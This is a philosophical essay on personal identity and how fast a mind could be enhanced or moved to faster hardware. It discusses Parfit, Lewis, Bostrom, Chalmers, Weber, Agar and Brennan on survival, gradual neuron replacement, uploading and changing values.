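If the limit is set in subjective days, it almost vanishes when measured in outside time. Seven subjective days take about ten minutes at a thousandfold speed-up and about six-tenths of a second at a millionfold speed-up. In that six-tenths of a second, a mind could lose more than 99% of its links to its original self and still meet Parfit's test.

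### Whether small steps preserve a person or hide the loss

The philosopher David Lewis drew a different conclusion from the same kind of fading. In a 1976 essay, he imagined Methuselah, who lives for 969 years in the Bible, changing in opinions and character as new memories crowded out old ones. Lewis treated a person as a series of brief stages, all closely enough related to one another. He arbitrarily chose 137 years as the point beyond which two stages are too weakly connected to belong to one person. By that measure, Methuselah at 300 is a different person from Methuselah at 100, even though he changed gradually.

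As *Is Connectedness Necessary to What Matters in Survival?* (2001) explains, Lewis accepted that a body which outlives its mental connections later houses a different person, and that one body can house more than one person at once. In his view, every 137-year stretch of Methuselah's life is a person, and these stretches overlap, so at any moment he is very many people. Lewis tried to make this easier to believe by counting all the people who share a present stage as one for the time being.

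Parfit's chain requires only neighbouring stages to be closely linked, while Lewis's rule requires this of every pair. For a mind that loses 5% of its links at each step, Parfit's chain can go on indefinitely. If Lewis's cut-off were 10% of the original links, the same mind would be too weakly connected to its starting point after 45 steps. That would take 45 years at one step a year, or 45 days at one step a day. On Lewis's view, then, going slowly through a radical transformation only delays the point at which the original person ceases to exist.

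The fading in Methuselah's case would depend on subjective time, since it comes from new experiences replacing old ones. An emulation with his memory would live through 137 subjective years in about 50 calendar days at a thousandfold speed-up, or in 72 minutes at a millionfold. Better memory would slow the fading, so enhancing a very fast mind's memory might help it stay the same person for longer.

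Glannon argued that nobody could remain the same person for 200 years because their memories and plans wouldn't last that long. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) replies that people can already conceive of projects lasting hundreds of years, and that the old often remember their early adulthood well. He also notes that adults don't remember being small children, and small children make no plans for decades ahead, so by Glannon's reasoning it would be undesirable for a child to grow up.

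Another argument for gradualism, which doesn't use chains, is that no series of small changes could end a person's existence because no single small change could. The same reasoning would prove that one grain of sand is a heap, since removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

Parfit's Combined Spectrum shows where this reasoning goes wrong for people. He imagines a series of possible operations on himself. In the first, the surgeons do nothing. In the second, they replace a few of his cells with cells like those of the film star Greta Garbo, so that he wakes up with a few of her apparent memories and a new enjoyment of acting. Each operation replaces slightly more than the one before. In the last, they destroy his brain and body and build an exact replica of Garbo, as she was at 30, from new matter. Parfit obviously survives the first operation but not the last,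 although neighbouring operations hardly differ.

Parfit concludes that for operations in the middle of the row, the question "Will that person be me?" has no answer. Someone who knew exactly which cells and memories would remain would already know everything there was to know. One could instead hold that there must be a sharp line somewhere in the row, so that replacing a few more cells makes the difference between life and death. Parfit finds this very hard to believe, especially as no experiment could find the line. The people who woke up would have opinions about who they were, but these wouldn't settle the matter. His view that the question can lack an answer is also his reply to Williams, whose argument assumes that the person in pain must either be you or not be you.

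The Combined Spectrum is a set of alternative operations, and a patient would undergo only one, so it doesn't describe gradual change. The change would be gradual if surgeons started with the second operation and moved a little further along the spectrum each day. The patient on each day would then be strongly connected to the patient on the day before. On the wide versions of Parfit's criterion, the original person would survive to the end, with Garbo's memories and character and none of their own.

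Many people would say that the original person was gone. Bostrom describes a similar case, in which an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, gradually turns into a near-copy of the composer Joseph Haydn, and says it isn't at all clear that Bloggs would survive. Anyone who shares this doubt gives more weight to connectedness than to the chain, and should reject the idea that gradual change guarantees survival. Parfit says that connectedness is the more important of the two relations, in theory and in practice. On his view, even if a slow transformation into Garbo counted as survival, it would destroy most of what people have reason to care about in surviving.

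The gradual change to Garbo is harmful because of what it removes. Bostrom points out that Bloggs has to lose his memories, goals and skills to become Haydn, while someone becoming posthuman could keep theirs and add to them.

### Bostrom's seven conditions

Bostrom lists seven conditions, including gradual change, under which he thinks the case for surviving a large cognitive or emotional enhancement is strongest. He doesn't say which conditions limit the pace of enhancement, or whether to measure that pace in external or subjective time, but most of the answers follow from the conditions themselves.

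| Condition | Effect on pace | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| The changes add or improve abilities without sacrificing old ones | None | – |
| The changes happen gradually over an extended period | Limits it, by an unstated amount | Unstated |
| The person freely and competently chooses each step | Limits it to the speed of good decisions | Mostly subjective |
| The new abilities don't stop the person using the old ones from time to time | Little | Mostly subjective |
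| The person keeps their old memories and many basic desires and dispositions | Limits it only if faster change destroys more of them | Mostly subjective |
| The person keeps many old relationships and social connections | Limits it to what those relationships can bear | Calendar, unless the other people are equally fast |
| The change fits the person's life story and view of themselves | Limits it to the time needed to make sense of each change | Mostly subjective |

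A fast mind could meet most of these conditions quickly. If an enhancement took a hundred steps and the person thought for a subjective week before choosing each one, the decisions would take nearly two subjective years. At a thousandfold speed-up, that is about 17 hours of clock time. Getting used to each new ability would take additional time, but the speed-up would shorten most of that too.

For the fast mind, a friend who thinks at ordinary speed and comes to dinner once a week would arrive every 19 subjective years. The fast mind could slow down to ordinary speed for two hours of every calendar day to see friends and family, but it would live through about two and a half years in the other 22 hours. Its friends would have one day to get used to the changes from those years. To keep those friendships, it would have to enhance itself at a pace they could follow, spend much more of its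 life at their speed, or persuade them to speed up too.

Bostrom doesn't treat the seven conditions as strictly necessary. He thinks someone could fail to meet a few and still keep enough of their identity for the change to be worthwhile. He also thinks we shouldn't hold technological change to a stricter standard than emigration, a new career or a religious conversion. A convert may change their values, habits and friends within months, but their family doesn't usually conclude that they have died.

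Bostrom then compares becoming posthuman with growing up. You are vastly more capable than you were as a baby, though you have lost some abilities, such as learning a new language without an accent. On a generous definition of identity, you survived these changes and could also survive becoming posthuman. A stricter definition might rule that out, but it would also imply that you didn't survive childhood, and nobody thinks growing up is a disaster for the child. He adds that if people normally went on to become posthuman, we would see failing to do so as a misfortune.

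The comparison is good evidence that a person can survive a very large gain in ability, but it doesn't show how fast the gain could be. Growing up takes about twenty years, and parents, siblings and a home usually stay in place for much of that time. A baby also has few plans or commitments for the change to disrupt, which was the weakness in Walker's island example. An adult has many more, so a transformation of the same size might break more links in an adult than in a child.

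### Doubts about the pattern

Many transhumanists believe that a person is a pattern of memories, values and ways of thinking, and can survive as long as that pattern does. Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, doubts that this view justifies the enhancements they hope for. If the enhanced being would be somebody else, then you haven't been enhanced.

Schneider revives Reid's objection about the general who forgot his flogging, but Parfit's chain answers that objection as it stands. Her stronger point is that people who hold the pattern view don't say how much the pattern can change before the person is gone. A person would clearly survive having cells repaired as they age, and clearly wouldn't survive having their childhood erased. But she thinks the path to superhuman intelligence probably runs through cases in between, such as adding a memory chip to help with law school, adding a bat's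 echolocation, or erasing a bad relationship. She warns that this may be "the technophile's alluring path to suicide" unless somebody can say which of these changes a person would survive.

Schneider considers one rule that could separate safe changes from dangerous ones. Since people normally survive from moment to moment, an enhancement should be safe if it mimics the way the brain naturally changes. Read as a rule about pace, this would be far stricter than Parfit's threshold, because it would tie enhancement to the rate at which brains already change. In a sped-up emulation, natural change would speed up too, so the limit would apply in subjective time. But Schneider doubts that the rule would permit the enhancements that would make someone posthuman, since a new sense, for example, has no natural counterpart at any speed.

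*Transhumanism and Personal Identity* (Hughes, 2013) describes the transhumanist philosopher Max More's argument that a person can survive a radical transformation if the result is consistent with their earlier values or fulfils them. He puts values at the core of identity for most people, so those who strongly value changing themselves could survive greater changes than those who don't. On this view, the direction of a change matters more than its pace. An odd implication is that whether a person survives an operation could depend on their attitude towards it.

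Hughes thinks the self is an illusion that the brain produces, as David Hume argued in the eighteenth century. On this view, identity can't set a speed limit on enhancement, because there is no self for rapid enhancement to destroy. The usual selfish reason for enhancement also fails, because there is no lasting self to enjoy the result.

### A dilemma for transhumanists

Weir (2024) argues in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* that many transhumanists face this difficulty without noticing it. His argument concerns the plan to move people onto artificial hardware by uploading them or replacing their nervous systems. He leaves open how far it applies to more modest enhancements.

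Weir asks you to imagine that surgeons are about to replace half your brain with powerful silicon circuits. You know that somebody with many of your traits will wake up, but you want to know whether it will be you. On the intuitive view of identity, the answer must be a definite yes or no, and it depends on a fact beyond the physical and psychological ones, perhaps the presence of an indivisible soul. On the revisionary view, which Parfit held, survival is only physical or psychological continuity, so there may be no definite answer, just as there may be none to whether England was the same nation after the Norman Conquest.

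Transhumanists want to become posthuman mainly so that they themselves can escape death and enjoy a better life. Weir follows Parfit in thinking that this strong concern for one's own survival makes sense only on the intuitive view. On the revisionary view, survival is a matter of degree and we choose more or less arbitrarily how much continuity counts, so nothing important can depend on where we draw the line. But transhumanists assume the revisionary view when they argue that a person could survive uploading because a pattern is preserved. Weir concludes that their reason for wanting the change contradicts their reason for thinking it possible.

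Weir discusses several replies, including Ernest Sosa's argument that learning what something consists of needn't make it less valuable. Someone who loves cubes and learns that a cube is a solid with six square faces should start valuing such solids. Weir answers that someone who values amethyst because they think it magically prevents drunkenness can reasonably value it less when they discover that it is ordinary violet quartz. Which comparison fits depends on whether continuity gives us most of what we wanted from survival or we wanted something it can't provide.

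Mark Johnston accepted that identity might not matter in some bizarre cases, such as a machine making two equally good copies of a person, but thought it still matters in ordinary life. Weir replies that transhumanists are proposing those bizarre cases. Lewis hoped to show that caring about continuity is the same as caring about one's own survival, but Weir notes that Lewis called his own cut-off point more or less arbitrary. Weir is also unpersuaded by Chalmers's argument that a person would survive a move to new hardware if the replacement were gradual.

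The remaining option is to value continuity for itself and stop worrying about identity. Bostrom has suggested this might be enough. Weir thinks the view is coherent but much less appealing, and says he would find it unsettling to leave behind digital replicas of himself if none of them was really him.

A broader reply is that if the revisionary view is true, it is true of everybody, including people who never enhance themselves. Someone who wants to wake up tomorrow would also have only continuity to look forward to. That weakens the claim that death is a unique catastrophe, but it doesn't make enhancement a worse choice than staying the same. Enhancement would be worse only if it preserved less of what matters, and a person who gained new abilities while keeping their memories, plans and character might lose very little.

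On the intuitive view, survival depends on a soul or some other extra fact, and nobody can tell whether it would last through a thousand small steps any better than through one large one. If this view is right, Weir advises keeping enhancements as moderate as possible. He gives much the same advice to people who value continuity, since small changes preserve more of it. Because the advice concerns the size of a change, a person who followed it could make a small change in a second but would have reason to refuse a large one even if it took a thousand years.

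## Whether a move to faster hardware has to be gradual

A mind that starts in a brain can run much faster only if it stops running on neurons. A perfect move to a computer would preserve all the person's memories, plans, abilities and traits, so psychological connectedness would be complete whether the move took a second or a century. People still disagree about whether the mind in the computer would be the same person, and some think the answer depends on how gradual the move is.

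### Two ways out of a brain

In scan and copy, technicians freeze a brain or preserve it with chemicals, slice it thinly, and record where the neurons are and how they connect. The slicing destroys the original brain. They then load the record into a computer model of how neurons behave and start the model. Experience would stop when the technicians preserved the brain and resume when the model started, so a scan that lasted a year would take no subjective time.

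In gradual replacement, the patient stays awake while machines take over the neurons' work. *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986) describes how a robot surgeon might do this. The surgeon measures a clump of about 100 neurons, writes a program that models it, and feeds the program the same inputs. Tiny relays let the patient switch between the clump and the program by pressing a button. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the clump and starts on the next one.

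A human brain has about 860 million clumps of this size, so at one minute each the operation would take more than 1,600 years. A later version by Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, is faster because the surgeon works through the brain in layers, each a fraction of a millimetre deep. If each layer were half a millimetre thick and took ten minutes, ten centimetres of brain would take about 33 hours.

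In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) describes a method in which tiny robots each attach to one neuron, learn to imitate it, take over its role and then move on to another. When he discusses survival, he imagines larger steps, in which silicon circuits replace 1% of a man's brain every month for 100 months.

### Chalmers's two arguments

Chalmers first asks whether the finished upload would be conscious. He assumes that every new part responds exactly as the old one did, so the patient behaves normally throughout the replacement. If consciousness vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron, or part of one, would have to end it. If it faded, a patient might at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that colours looked the same. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that consciousness would last. Someone who thinks consciousness requires living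 cells can still believe that it would fade, since by Chalmers's assumption the patient's behaviour wouldn't reveal it.

His argument about identity concerns Dave, a patient who has 1% of his brain replaced each month. After one month, he is presumably still Dave. If he is the same person each month as the month before, then he is still Dave after 100 months. Anyone who denies this has to say that one of the replacements killed him. If the steps were single neurons, they would have to say that replacing one neuron can kill a person, although healthy people lose neurons all the time.

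This has the same form as the argument about the heap of sand, as Chalmers recognises. A critic could say that Dave survives a little less with each step. Chalmers answers that the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains would then be slowly killing us too. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Schneider quotes, claims that neurons change all their molecules within a month. He exaggerates, because most neurons keep the same DNA for life, but they replace most of their proteins within weeks. The new molecules are of the same kind as the old ones, so this turnover is better evidence that people can survive having their matter replaced than that they can survive a change to a different kind of matter.

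Chalmers thinks continuous consciousness is an extremely strong basis for survival. Replacing one neuron wouldn't interrupt a person's experience, so a single stream of consciousness could last through the whole operation. The argument doesn't require the operation to take months.

He also gives an argument that a person would not survive being scanned and copied. Suppose a scanner leaves the brain unharmed, so there is now a biological Dave and a digital one. It seems natural to say that the biological man is Dave, with a right to Dave's house and friends, and that the digital one is a copy. If so, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could turn the copy into Dave.

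One reply is that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, so Dave would survive as the digital Dave only if the biological one were gone. But then Dave's survival would depend on what happened to somebody else. Chalmers thinks the best reply is that Dave splits and survives as both.

The philosopher Eric Olson illustrates the worry about copies with a story in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*. A British society wants to use an old scan of Wittgenstein's brain to create a replica it can question without distressing the man himself. An Austrian society wants to use the same scan to bring back the real Wittgenstein. Both would have to do exactly the same thing, so nothing seems to determine which society gets the original.

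Philosophers are divided over similar cases. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 professional philosophers whether a traveller survives when a machine destroys the traveller and builds a duplicate from new matter. Of these, 38% accepted or leaned towards survival, and 31% towards death. Chalmers is inclined to think he would survive scan and copy but would hesitate to try it. He is reasonably confident that he would survive gradual replacement, which he calls the safest method.

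### The same replacements at different speeds

Chalmers then speeds up the gradual procedure. If Dave can survive it over several years, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive it over hours, minutes or seconds. The table shows what each schedule would require for 86 billion neurons. Ten milliseconds is roughly how long a signal takes to pass from one neuron to the next.

| Length of the procedure | Neurons replaced per second | Neurons replaced in 10 milliseconds |
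|---|---|---|
| 100 months | About 330 | 3 |
| 100 days | 10,000 | 100 |
| 24 hours | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 1 hour | 24 million | 240,000 |
| 1 second | 86 billion | 860 million, or 1% of the brain |

Even the slowest schedule replaces hundreds of neurons every second. In the one-second version, many new parts wouldn't send any signal before the last neuron was replaced, because cortical neurons fire only a few times a second. Chalmers accepts that the case for continuous consciousness weakens once large chunks of the brain change from one moment to the next. At the extreme, machines replace the whole brain at once.

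Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, use the extreme case of instant replacement to argue that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy must have the same outcome. They assume that both procedures work perfectly and produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. In their version of instant replacement, a tiny device beside each neuron learns to imitate it, and then someone flips a switch that makes all the devices take over at once.

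Wiley and Koene argue that instant replacement differs from scan and copy only in distance. Each replacement device sits 0.01 to 0.1 millimetres from its neuron, while a copied brain might be across the room. If survival depended on distance, either there would have to be an arbitrary cut-off, or a brain built two metres away would preserve less of the person than an identical one built one metre away. Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider objected that in uploading, a person would have to jump to the computer without crossing the space between. Wiley and Koene reply that in gradual replacement, each neuron's role also jumps to the device beside it.

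They add that these tiny jumps total hundreds or even thousands of kilometres, so a few more metres shouldn't matter. The sum is correct but means little, because it combines many separate jumps and nothing travels the total distance. If a thousand people each step one metre to the left, each has still moved only one metre.

Wiley and Koene apply the same argument to speed. If speed affected survival, either replacement would become fatal at a precise rate, or a transfer over a week would preserve more of the person than a transfer over a day, even though the finished brains are identical. They find both options implausible and point out that no test could detect the difference. The simpler theory is that the rate of replacement has no effect on survival. They conclude that people survive both the slow and the fast procedure or neither, and they favour the view that people survive both.

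The difficulty of drawing a line between the two procedures doesn't prove that they are the same. No exact number of grains turns sand into a heap, yet a heap differs from a single grain. Wiley and Koene answer that everyone agrees a heap differs from a grain, whereas the question here is whether the two procedures differ at all. That is a fair defence, but it means the sequence of cases can't settle the question by itself. Their argument also needs the claim that if the finished brains are identical, nothing else can affect whether the person survives.

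That claim is doubtful, because whether something is the original can depend on its history. Olson points out that an atom-for-atom replica of the Rosetta Stone, made today, wouldn't be the stone carved in the second century BC. Yet no examination of the replica could reveal the difference.

Instant replacement also differs from every gradual transfer because it has no stages in which old neurons and new parts work together. Even a one-second transfer would have such stages if the machines replaced a few neurons at a time. Something true of every case in a sequence can be false at its limit, just as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on are all greater than zero but their limit is zero. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the person survives a gradual transfer because of these intermediate stages. The sequence of faster and faster transfers is therefore a good reason to doubt that a transfer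 over years is safer than one over hours, but a weaker reason to think that instant replacement is just as safe.

### Joining a working brain

*Mind Uploading*, a post on the blog Conscious Entities, explains why the intermediate stages might matter. It compares a person to one particular session of a computer game. Reproducing the same session later creates a twin of the first. In gradual replacement, new neurons join a session in progress, whereas scanning and copying the brain ends that session and starts another.

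Wiley (2019) replies in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity* that nobody has established that identity depends on an unbroken stream of consciousness. Some support comes from certain operations on the aorta, in which surgeons cool patients until their brains show no electrical activity, then stop their circulation for perhaps half an hour. Nobody thinks a different person wakes up. But these patients keep their own neurons, so the operations show only that a person can survive a pause in brain activity.

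In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber explains more precisely why pace could matter. A tree can survive the gradual replacement of all its cells, but Weber thinks that replacing them all in an instant would give us a new tree. He explains this by immanent causation, in which an object's earlier state causes its later state from within. A new part does not at first count as one of the established parts that keep the object going, but it becomes one after working with the rest for a while.

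Weber illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become established. If one part is replaced per unit of time, 97% of the parts at a given moment are established. At five parts per unit the figure is 85%, and at ten it is 70%. More generally, if a new part takes a time *w* to become established and the whole replacement takes a time *T*, the established share is

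1 − *w*/*T*

If survival required at least 90% of the parts to be established at every moment, replacing them all would take at least ten times *w*, the time a new part takes to become established. Weber doesn't say what share a person needs or how long *w* is for an artificial neuron. If *w* were ten milliseconds, the whole transfer could take a tenth of a second. If it were four weeks, the transfer would take at least 40 weeks.

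On this account, it might also be possible to remove all the biological neurons at once if artificial neurons had shared their work for months beforehand. The artificial neurons would already be established parts of the brain, so the person could survive a sudden switch-off of the remaining biological tissue. Wiley and Koene's example is different because their devices only monitor the neurons until the switch.

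A stricter view would require living tissue to take part in every step. But in Chalmers's example, the brain is already 99% silicon when the last replacement begins. The requirement hardly limits the pace if a little living tissue is enough, but if most of the brain has to be alive, the later steps fail however slowly they happen. Weber avoids this problem by allowing silicon parts, once established, to help incorporate the next ones.

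Weber accepts that his view leaves either a sharp cut-off or a range of borderline cases, but thinks the same is true of trees and cars. He claims only that it is reasonable to prefer gradual replacement to scan and copy, not that he has proved a person would survive it.

### Views on which slowing down doesn't help

Some philosophers hold that nobody could survive a move to faster hardware, whether by copying or by gradual replacement. Olson argues in *To be human is to be animal* that we are biological organisms. If he is right, copying the information in a brain doesn't move the organism to the new hardware. Francescotti (2021) notes that if an animal has to remain sufficiently organic, the view that we are animals seems to conflict with the tempting idea that we would survive a gradual change into something inorganic.

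The organism view could still allow a person to have an artificial brain. Weber points out that on the standard version, someone could survive having their brain replaced if the rest of the organism stayed alive. Moravec's patient wouldn't meet this condition, because the old body dies when the surgeon disconnects it. A person who kept their body alive might survive with a faster brain, but would still have slow eyes and muscles.

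Corabi and Schneider are pessimistic about both gradual replacement and scan and copy, because they think the same problems arise for both. Goldwater objects in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* (2021) that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, like a novel, and that leading theories of identity treat a mind as a particular thing. Wiley and Koene welcome the comparison with books, since two copies can contain the same book. Moravec goes further and says, "You are not dead until the last copy is erased." His view would make scan and copy safe at any speed, but it would also allow one person to exist in a thousand places at once.

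### When the extra speed arrives

A patient who chooses gradual replacement may have to wait until almost the end to think any faster. In Moravec's description, the computer has a control marked "speed", which stays on "slow" during the operation so that the simulation stays in step with the remaining brain. The patient turns it up only after the operation, and then thinks a thousand times faster.

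The same should be true of any mind that is part brain and part computer, though nobody has built one to test this inference. It assumes that the remaining biological neurons are scattered through the brain, that the artificial neurons need their signals, and that thinking depends on the relative timing of those signals. If so, the fast artificial neurons would have to wait for signals from the slower biological ones.

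If each neuron gets signals from 5,000 others at random, and a share *q* of neurons is still biological, the chance that an artificial neuron has no slow inputs is

(1 − *q*)⁵⁰⁰⁰

With 1% of the biological neurons left, practically every artificial neuron would still have at least one slow input. More than 99% would with one in a thousand left, and about 39% would with one in ten thousand left. Chalmers's 100-month schedule wouldn't get down to one in a thousand until the last three days, or one in ten thousand until the last seven hours. The patient would therefore spend more than eight years thinking at about the usual speed.

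Some speed-up might come sooner if neurons could do without their slowest inputs, or if surgeons replaced a whole region that could do part of its work alone. But if half the steps in a chain of thought still went through living neurons, the chain could run at most twice as fast, by Amdahl's law. Running one region faster could also disturb learning, because many synapses grow stronger or weaker depending on which of the two neurons they connect fires first, often when both fire within about 20 milliseconds of each other.

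The devices also need time to learn to imitate the neurons. If each device took an hour to learn one neuron, finishing in 100 days would take about 36 million devices working at once. An hour might be too short, because a neuron that helps with a rare task may go weeks without doing so. Wiley and Koene set aside technical limits like these and assume perfect copying at every speed.

While the brain is part biological, subjective time and calendar time pass at about the same rate. If new parts need months to become established, the patient has to wait those months. Someone who plans to run a thousand times faster would give up about 8,300 subjective years by choosing a 100-month transfer over an immediate scan and copy.

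A mind already running on fast hardware would have a much shorter wait if it wanted to move again. If the old and new machines ran at the same speed, 100 subjective months of gradual replacement would take about three calendar days at a thousandfold speed-up, and less than four and a half minutes at a millionfold speed-up.

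## Whether values and attachments call for a slower pace

Rapid enhancement might be unwise even if a person would certainly survive it, because they could wake up no longer caring about their marriage, their work or anything else that mattered to them the day before. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2013), the philosopher Nicholas Agar uses this possibility to argue for a limit. He accepts moderate enhancement, which improves abilities to levels within or just beyond what humans can now reach, but rejects radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond that. According to Blackford's *Destiny and Desire* (2021), Agar's benchmarks in an earlier book were Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and Jeanne Calment's lifespan of 122 years.

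### Why old attachments might fade

Agar's argument starts from autobiographical memory, a person's memory of events in their own life. The philosopher John Danaher sets out the steps in an article for the IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics. The brain keeps an outline of each event rather than a recording, and the person fills in the rest when remembering, using their present knowledge, skills and interests. Ronald Reagan, who had Alzheimer's disease, reportedly forgot that he had been president of the United States. Agar suspects that Reagan still had the outlines but had lost the background knowledge he needed to fill them in.

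Radical enhancement would leave a person's knowledge in place but might change their interests. Danaher cycled 120 kilometres on the morning he wrote his article, and the ride felt like a real achievement. A radically enhanced Danaher might find it too trivial to remember. In Iain M. Banks's novel *Matter*, a woman called Anaplian leaves a society at about the level of the sixteenth century, gains new senses and great strength, and cares less and less about who she used to be. Agar claims only that radical enhancement could have this effect, and that we would be wise not to risk it.

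People don't always forget what has become trivial. Many adults fondly remember learning to ride a bicycle, although riding one is now easy. A reviewer of Agar's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls its psychology speculative and suggests that enhancement might just as well strengthen personal memories. Like Yudkowsky, the reviewer expects smarter people to find harder problems. But Agar fears the loss of present interests, which new ones wouldn't restore.

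The same worry applies to relationships. *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* (Davies, 2016) describes Agar's concern that if only one partner undergoes radical enhancement, that partner may grow bored with the couple's shared pastimes, and the relationship may become like one between an adult and a child. If both partners do it, their new interests may diverge. Davies thinks Agar is too pessimistic. Someone who loves Bach might move on to unimaginably complex music but would probably still love music, and couples of unequal intelligence can share food, sport, sex and travel. He thinks a large enough benefit could outweigh the danger.

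Speed alone seems to threaten a person's interests less than greater ability does. A mind that ran a thousand times faster but was no more capable would find a Jane Austen novel just as subtle and would need as many subjective hours to read it. Its attachments to people at ordinary speed would still be at risk, because the subjective waits between meetings would be long.

Agar also thinks that part of the value of a skill comes from developing it. The reviewer describes his example of a brain chip with the abilities of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Someone with the chip could play superbly but would miss the experience of becoming good. This is a reason to gain abilities slowly, but only in subjective time. At a thousandfold speed-up, a mind could spend ten subjective years learning chess in less than four calendar days.

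### Whose values should decide

Agar (2018), in *Transformative change in Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, argues that we should give our attitudes before a transformative change priority over those we expect to have afterwards. Even if an enhanced person were delighted with the change, that shouldn't settle whether to make it. Agar's example is the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which people turn into "pod people" who keep their memories but no longer feel love or ambition. The pod people are content and want everyone else to join them. Agar thinks their way of life isn't objectively worse than ours, but that it would still be a mistake for a human to choose it.

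In Davies's more ordinary example, a young radical who fears becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father has a reason to prevent it, even if her older self would be pleased with how she turned out. Davies concludes that the argument depends on what matters to a particular person and doesn't need Agar's appeal to values that humans share as a species.

If someone's IQ went from 100 to 160 overnight, they would still be within the present human range, so the enhancement would be moderate by Agar's definition. But they might have little left in common with the person they were. If the danger is losing touch with an earlier self, a measure of enhancement should give more weight to the distance from that self than to the distance from the human limit.

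### Danaher's questions and Agar's answers

Bostrom's comparison between enhancement and growing up, which he has also made with the philosopher Toby Ord, challenges Agar because most adults are glad they grew up despite losing their childhood interests. Agar replies that adulthood is special because adults can make final plans for their lives. A child's plans are provisional, which is why parents don't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, however persuasive the child's reasons. Someone who expected to become posthuman would have to treat their adult plans as provisional too, with no posthuman parents to guide them. If each enhanced self wanted further enhancement, the person might never settle down.

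In *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher objected that Agar comes close to making his conclusion true by definition, because he seems to define adulthood as the stage after which no further change of values is desirable. Agar replied in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014) that an adult's authority over their own life comes from their rational capacities. He added that children should defer to their future adult selves because they expect to grow up and mostly want to, but that adults who don't expect radical enhancement have no reason to defer to an imaginary enhanced judge.

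This part of Agar's case doesn't support going slowly. If expecting the next enhancement makes a person's plans provisional, spreading the process over centuries prolongs the problem, while a quick change to a stable state would shorten it. Davies compares endless enhancement to walking along an infinite beach that gets slightly better with every step. Someone who never stops walking never gets to enjoy the beach, but most people can choose a spot and sit down, even if the choice is arbitrary.

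Danaher also asked why a person couldn't become posthuman gradually, with each stage strongly linked to the one before. Agar replied that sudden dementia is more frightening than gradual dementia, but people should try to prevent both. This is a good reason to think a slow pace can't make a bad change good, but little reason to think enhancement is bad, because dementia takes abilities away.

Davies gives an example that supports Agar without involving any loss of ability. A young couple, deeply in love, go into politics and slowly drift apart until they stay married only for appearances. Neither regrets the outcome, but if they had foreseen it at the beginning, they would have had strong reasons to resist. Davies also points out that Agar has elsewhere written more favourably of gradual movement towards radical enhancement, if people could still relate to their former selves and their children.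 A slow change gives partners time to influence each other's development, which a sudden change doesn't.

Danaher pointed out that children born posthuman would have no earlier plans to lose. Agar agreed, and said there was nothing objectively inferior about being posthuman, though he defended parents who would rather have children they can relate to. Danaher also suggested that radical enhancement might be the only way to avoid death. Agar accepted that the risk could then be worth taking, just as it can be sensible to jump from an out-of-control car heading for a cliff. The strength of his case against radical enhancement therefore depends on how much a person has to lose and what would happen to them without it.

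### One moderate step per generation

Brennan accepts much of Agar's argument, but thinks it counts against radical change within one person's life, not against slow enhancement over many lives. Under his proposal, "weak transhumanism", people would adopt a set of moderate enhancements about once a generation, living with each set until it became normal before deciding whether to adopt another. After enough generations, people would be far more able than anyone is today, although nobody would have gone through a radical change.

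A baby born late in this process would need all the accumulated enhancements, which together would be radical. Brennan deals with this through three conditions:

- An enhancement's effects must be moderate compared with the individual's own baseline.
- Researchers should measure that baseline at the age of two or later.
- People must receive some enhancements before birth or in early childhood, so that the effects are already part of their baseline.

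He reasons that an infant has only a basic sense of self and few values to lose. On average, people also remember nothing from before their third birthday.

Brennan doesn't quantify "moderate". If each set of enhancements added 15 IQ points and a new set came every 25 years, the population would gain 0.6 points a year, or 150 points in 250 years. An adult alive when the programme began might gain only 15. Brennan admits that this would disappoint most transhumanists, because they would probably not live to benefit from radical enhancement. He says society should stop if the only available next step is radical.

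Brennan makes an exception for people who have fallen behind. If a community refused enhancement for generations, one of its members might want to join a society of radically enhanced people. He would allow that person to catch up through one radical enhancement, after a health assessment and fully informed consent. He compares this to voluntary euthanasia, because the person might "psychologically euthanise" themselves.

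Someone catching up risks losing as much of their old self as a pioneer who takes the same step first. Brennan treats them differently because of the effects on other people. Agar fears that radically enhanced people would gain a higher moral status, so that rescuers at a fire would have a duty to save them first, for example. A pioneer could help create such a divide, while someone catching up would move to the better side of an existing one. If informed consent is enough to justify the risk to oneself, Brennan's limit is mainly there to protect other people.

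The limit also rules out moving to a faster substrate. Brennan lists uploading among the clear cases of radical enhancement, along with telepathy and running at 100 miles an hour. He relies on this exclusion to answer the worry that moderate steps could set off an intelligence explosion. Following Hutter, he argues that physical and biological limits would probably prevent one unless people uploaded their minds.

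Uploading probably doesn't have to be radical in the sense that worries Agar. A perfect upload that ran at ordinary speed, with no new abilities, would have the same interests and attachments as before. The danger would begin when it increased its speed or ability, and it could do that in moderate steps. If it doubled its speed every 25 years, it would pass a thousandfold speed-up after 250 years. If it increased its speed by only 10% every 25 years, reaching that point would take more than 1,800 years.

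### Whether small steps only spread the loss

Brennan accepts that humanity as a whole could lose something under his plan. Our radically enhanced descendants might care as little about our lives as we do about those of *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species that died out more than 100,000 years ago. He thinks improvement would justify this loss, since each generation would choose whether to continue.

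This differs from the loss that Agar fears, because nobody would suddenly find their own marriage meaningless. Agar values Austen's novels for what we can learn from them about human beings. Readers ten generations from now might find the novels as simple as nursery rhymes, but they would never have loved them, so they wouldn't have lost anything they cared about. Someone alive today who wants Austen to have readers in 250 years does have something to lose, although ordinary changes in taste and language also threaten her future readership.

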